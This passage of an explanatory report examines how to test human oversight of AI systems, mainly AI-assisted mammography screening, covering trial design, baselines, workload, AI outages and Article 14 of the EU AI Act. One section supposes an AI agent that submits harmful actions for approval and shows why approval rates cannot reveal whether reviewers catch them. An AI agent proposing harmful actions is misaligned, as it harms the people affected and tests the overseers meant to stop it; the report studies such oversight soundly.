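| | Radiologists don't see the AI's output | Radiologists see the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every exam | Standard practice | Effect of seeing the output |
| AI score sets the number of readers | Effect of routing | MASAI's workflow |

In the two cells on the right, the radiologists would see the same scores and marks. The trial would need far more women than MASAI to detect differences in interval cancers, though it could measure recalls and reading time with fewer.

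The results of a randomised trial may not hold if the system used later differs from the one tested. MASAI used one version of one product at four sites in southwest Sweden, and a radiologist still read every exam. It therefore doesn't show that an AI could safely clear exams on its own, or that the same kind of tool would help under a different workflow. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefits from AI assistance in a study of American practice, where one radiologist reads each exam.

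Trials also need to prevent one workflow from affecting the other. If the same reviewers handle cases from both groups, habits they learn with the AI may carry over to the cases without it, making the two groups look more alike than they should. Randomising whole clinics or working weeks reduces this problem, but usually takes many more cases for the same precision.

### What should the system be compared with?

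The choice of baseline can decide whether a system looks like a success. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A hospital that compared the combination only with its doctors working alone would have called many of these systems an improvement, even where the AI would have done better by itself.

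The meta-analysis mostly covers people who made every decision with an AI's advice, and later work suggests that routing can do better. In the fact-checking experiment from the sixth section, a routed system was more accurate than either the AI alone or people who decided everything with the AI's help.

A test should therefore report the results of three arrangements on the same cases, or on randomised groups of cases:

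- the reviewers alone, working as they do now
- the AI alone, deciding every case
- the routed system

The first of these is hard to describe accurately. According to the abstract of *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024), AI compares well with individual radiologists but can't match the systems of several readers that countries such as Australia, Sweden and the UK use. Comparing AI with one radiologist would therefore make it look too good to a screening programme that uses two.

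Other evidence is less clear on that point. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which researchers compared all three arrangements on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. The 95% interval for AI alone ran from 7% fewer to 4% more, so it may have been about as good as two radiologists at finding cancer. These figures leave out recalls, and an AI can find more cancers if allowed to recall more women.

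The review also combined this trial with MASAI and a Korean study of single readers with AI support. On average, detection was 13% higher with AI, with an interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. The researchers advise against using this average because the three studies addressed different questions. To predict how a particular workflow will perform, an operator would learn more from the trial that most resembles it.

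### What should the test measure?

The test must count misses and false alarms over all cases, including those the AI settles itself and those it can't process. A system can have excellent results on the cases it sends to reviewers and still clear many positives. In the GEMINI screening study, the AI excluded about 10% of exams because they fell outside its intended use. The study's improvements don't apply to those women, so the average benefit would be smaller across everyone who attended screening.

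An average can hide a group that the system serves badly, and tests are often too small to reveal it. Warren and colleagues compared results with and without AI in 29 subgroups, 25 of which contained fewer than 300 cancers. Among women scanned on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI, but that group had only 35 cancers, so the difference amounts to two cancers. Finding no clear difference in a subgroup this small is weak evidence that the system works equally well there. An operator can deliberately collect more cases from small groups, as long as it corrects the overall figures for the oversampling.

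The test should time the work, including the steps that the AI adds, because hard cases take longer and counting cases can therefore greatly overstate the savings. In Warren and colleagues' study, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. The researchers assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, which reduces the time saved there to 36%. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation with 275,900 stored cases, arbitration also rose, from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases. In GEMINI's main proposed workflow, the saving would be 31% if one person did each arbitration and 19% if three did.

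**Performance when the AI fails.** An AI can fail by giving wrong answers or by giving none. To test the effect of wrong answers, reviewers should judge cases with known AI errors both with and without the AI, as in the British eye-tracking experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar Milan study in which six radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and a heatmap of the regions behind its result. A better design would vary the order, since readers' habits may change between sessions for reasons unrelated to the AI.

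In GEMINI, the AI gave no answer for 4,992 women, about 29% of the total, because an old coding error kept their images from reaching it. No harm followed, because readers were still double reading everything. If a clinic had already cut its staff to match a 31% lower workload, the same fault would have given its readers about 13% more work than planned, and a complete failure would have given them 45% more. Testers can switch the AI off without warning for a day and record how long the queue becomes and how many mistakes people make.

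### Why approval rates don't measure oversight

Operators can often track how frequently reviewers agree with the AI or override it without extra work. But unless they also know the right answers, they can't treat a high override rate as proof of independent judgment or a high approval rate as proof that the AI is good.

Suppose an AI agent asks people to approve 1,000 actions, 50 of which would do harm. The three invented reviewers below each approve 95% of the requests.

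| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every harmful action | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Recognises half of them | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Rejects one request in 20 at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95% |

The developer's records would be identical for all three. A fall in the approval rate would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that reviewers had become more careful or more distrustful, or that the agent had got worse.

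In GEMINI, senior readers reviewed exams that the AI had flagged but two readers had passed. They overrode 1,290 of the 1,345 flags (96%) and recalled the other 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Finding those cancers shows that the extra review was useful, but nobody can yet say how many of the overrides were right, because the follow-up that would reveal missed cancers isn't complete.

Time per decision has the same weakness. The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged exams and recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 17% when they spent one to two minutes. They may have rushed, but they may also have needed little time to dismiss an obviously harmless mark. In more than half of the rejections, they noted that the area looked the same as on earlier mammograms, which is quick to check and a good reason not to recall someone.

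Warren and colleagues could judge the overrides because they knew what had happened to the women. The arbitrators' rejections spared many healthy women a recall but also delayed some diagnoses, and an override rate would not have distinguished between the two.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in medicine, recruitment and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

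These duties were due to begin applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

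Article 14 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't prescribe a test. A provider could try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, a training course and a button for overriding the AI. But people can know about automation bias and still follow wrong advice, and an override button is useful only if they can tell when to press it. The clause about awareness concerns relying on the AI too much, so a provider could respond by making reviewers suspicious even of correct advice.

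A more convincing test would measure what reviewers do when the AI is wrong. The provider could mix cases with known answers into the ordinary queue, some with correct AI output and some with incorrect output, and intercept the decisions before they affected anyone. Similar reviewers would judge the same cases without the AI. If reviewers made more mistakes with incorrect output than without any, they would be relying on the AI too much, even if they said they were aware of the risk. The cases with correct output would show whether they were rejecting good advice.

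The test would have to be fairly large. If reviewers followed 20 of 100 wrong outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. The test should also use the kinds of error the AI makes on routed cases, since reviewers may reject an absurd output but accept a plausible one.

Testing reviewers isn't enough, because they can disregard the AI's output only on cases that reach their queue. The AI settles the rest, which would be three quarters of all exams in the simulated mammography system with a threshold of 0.20. Effective oversight of those cases would require random audits that check the AI's decisions against known or later confirmed answers, and someone with the authority to change the threshold or stop the system when the audits find too many mistakes.
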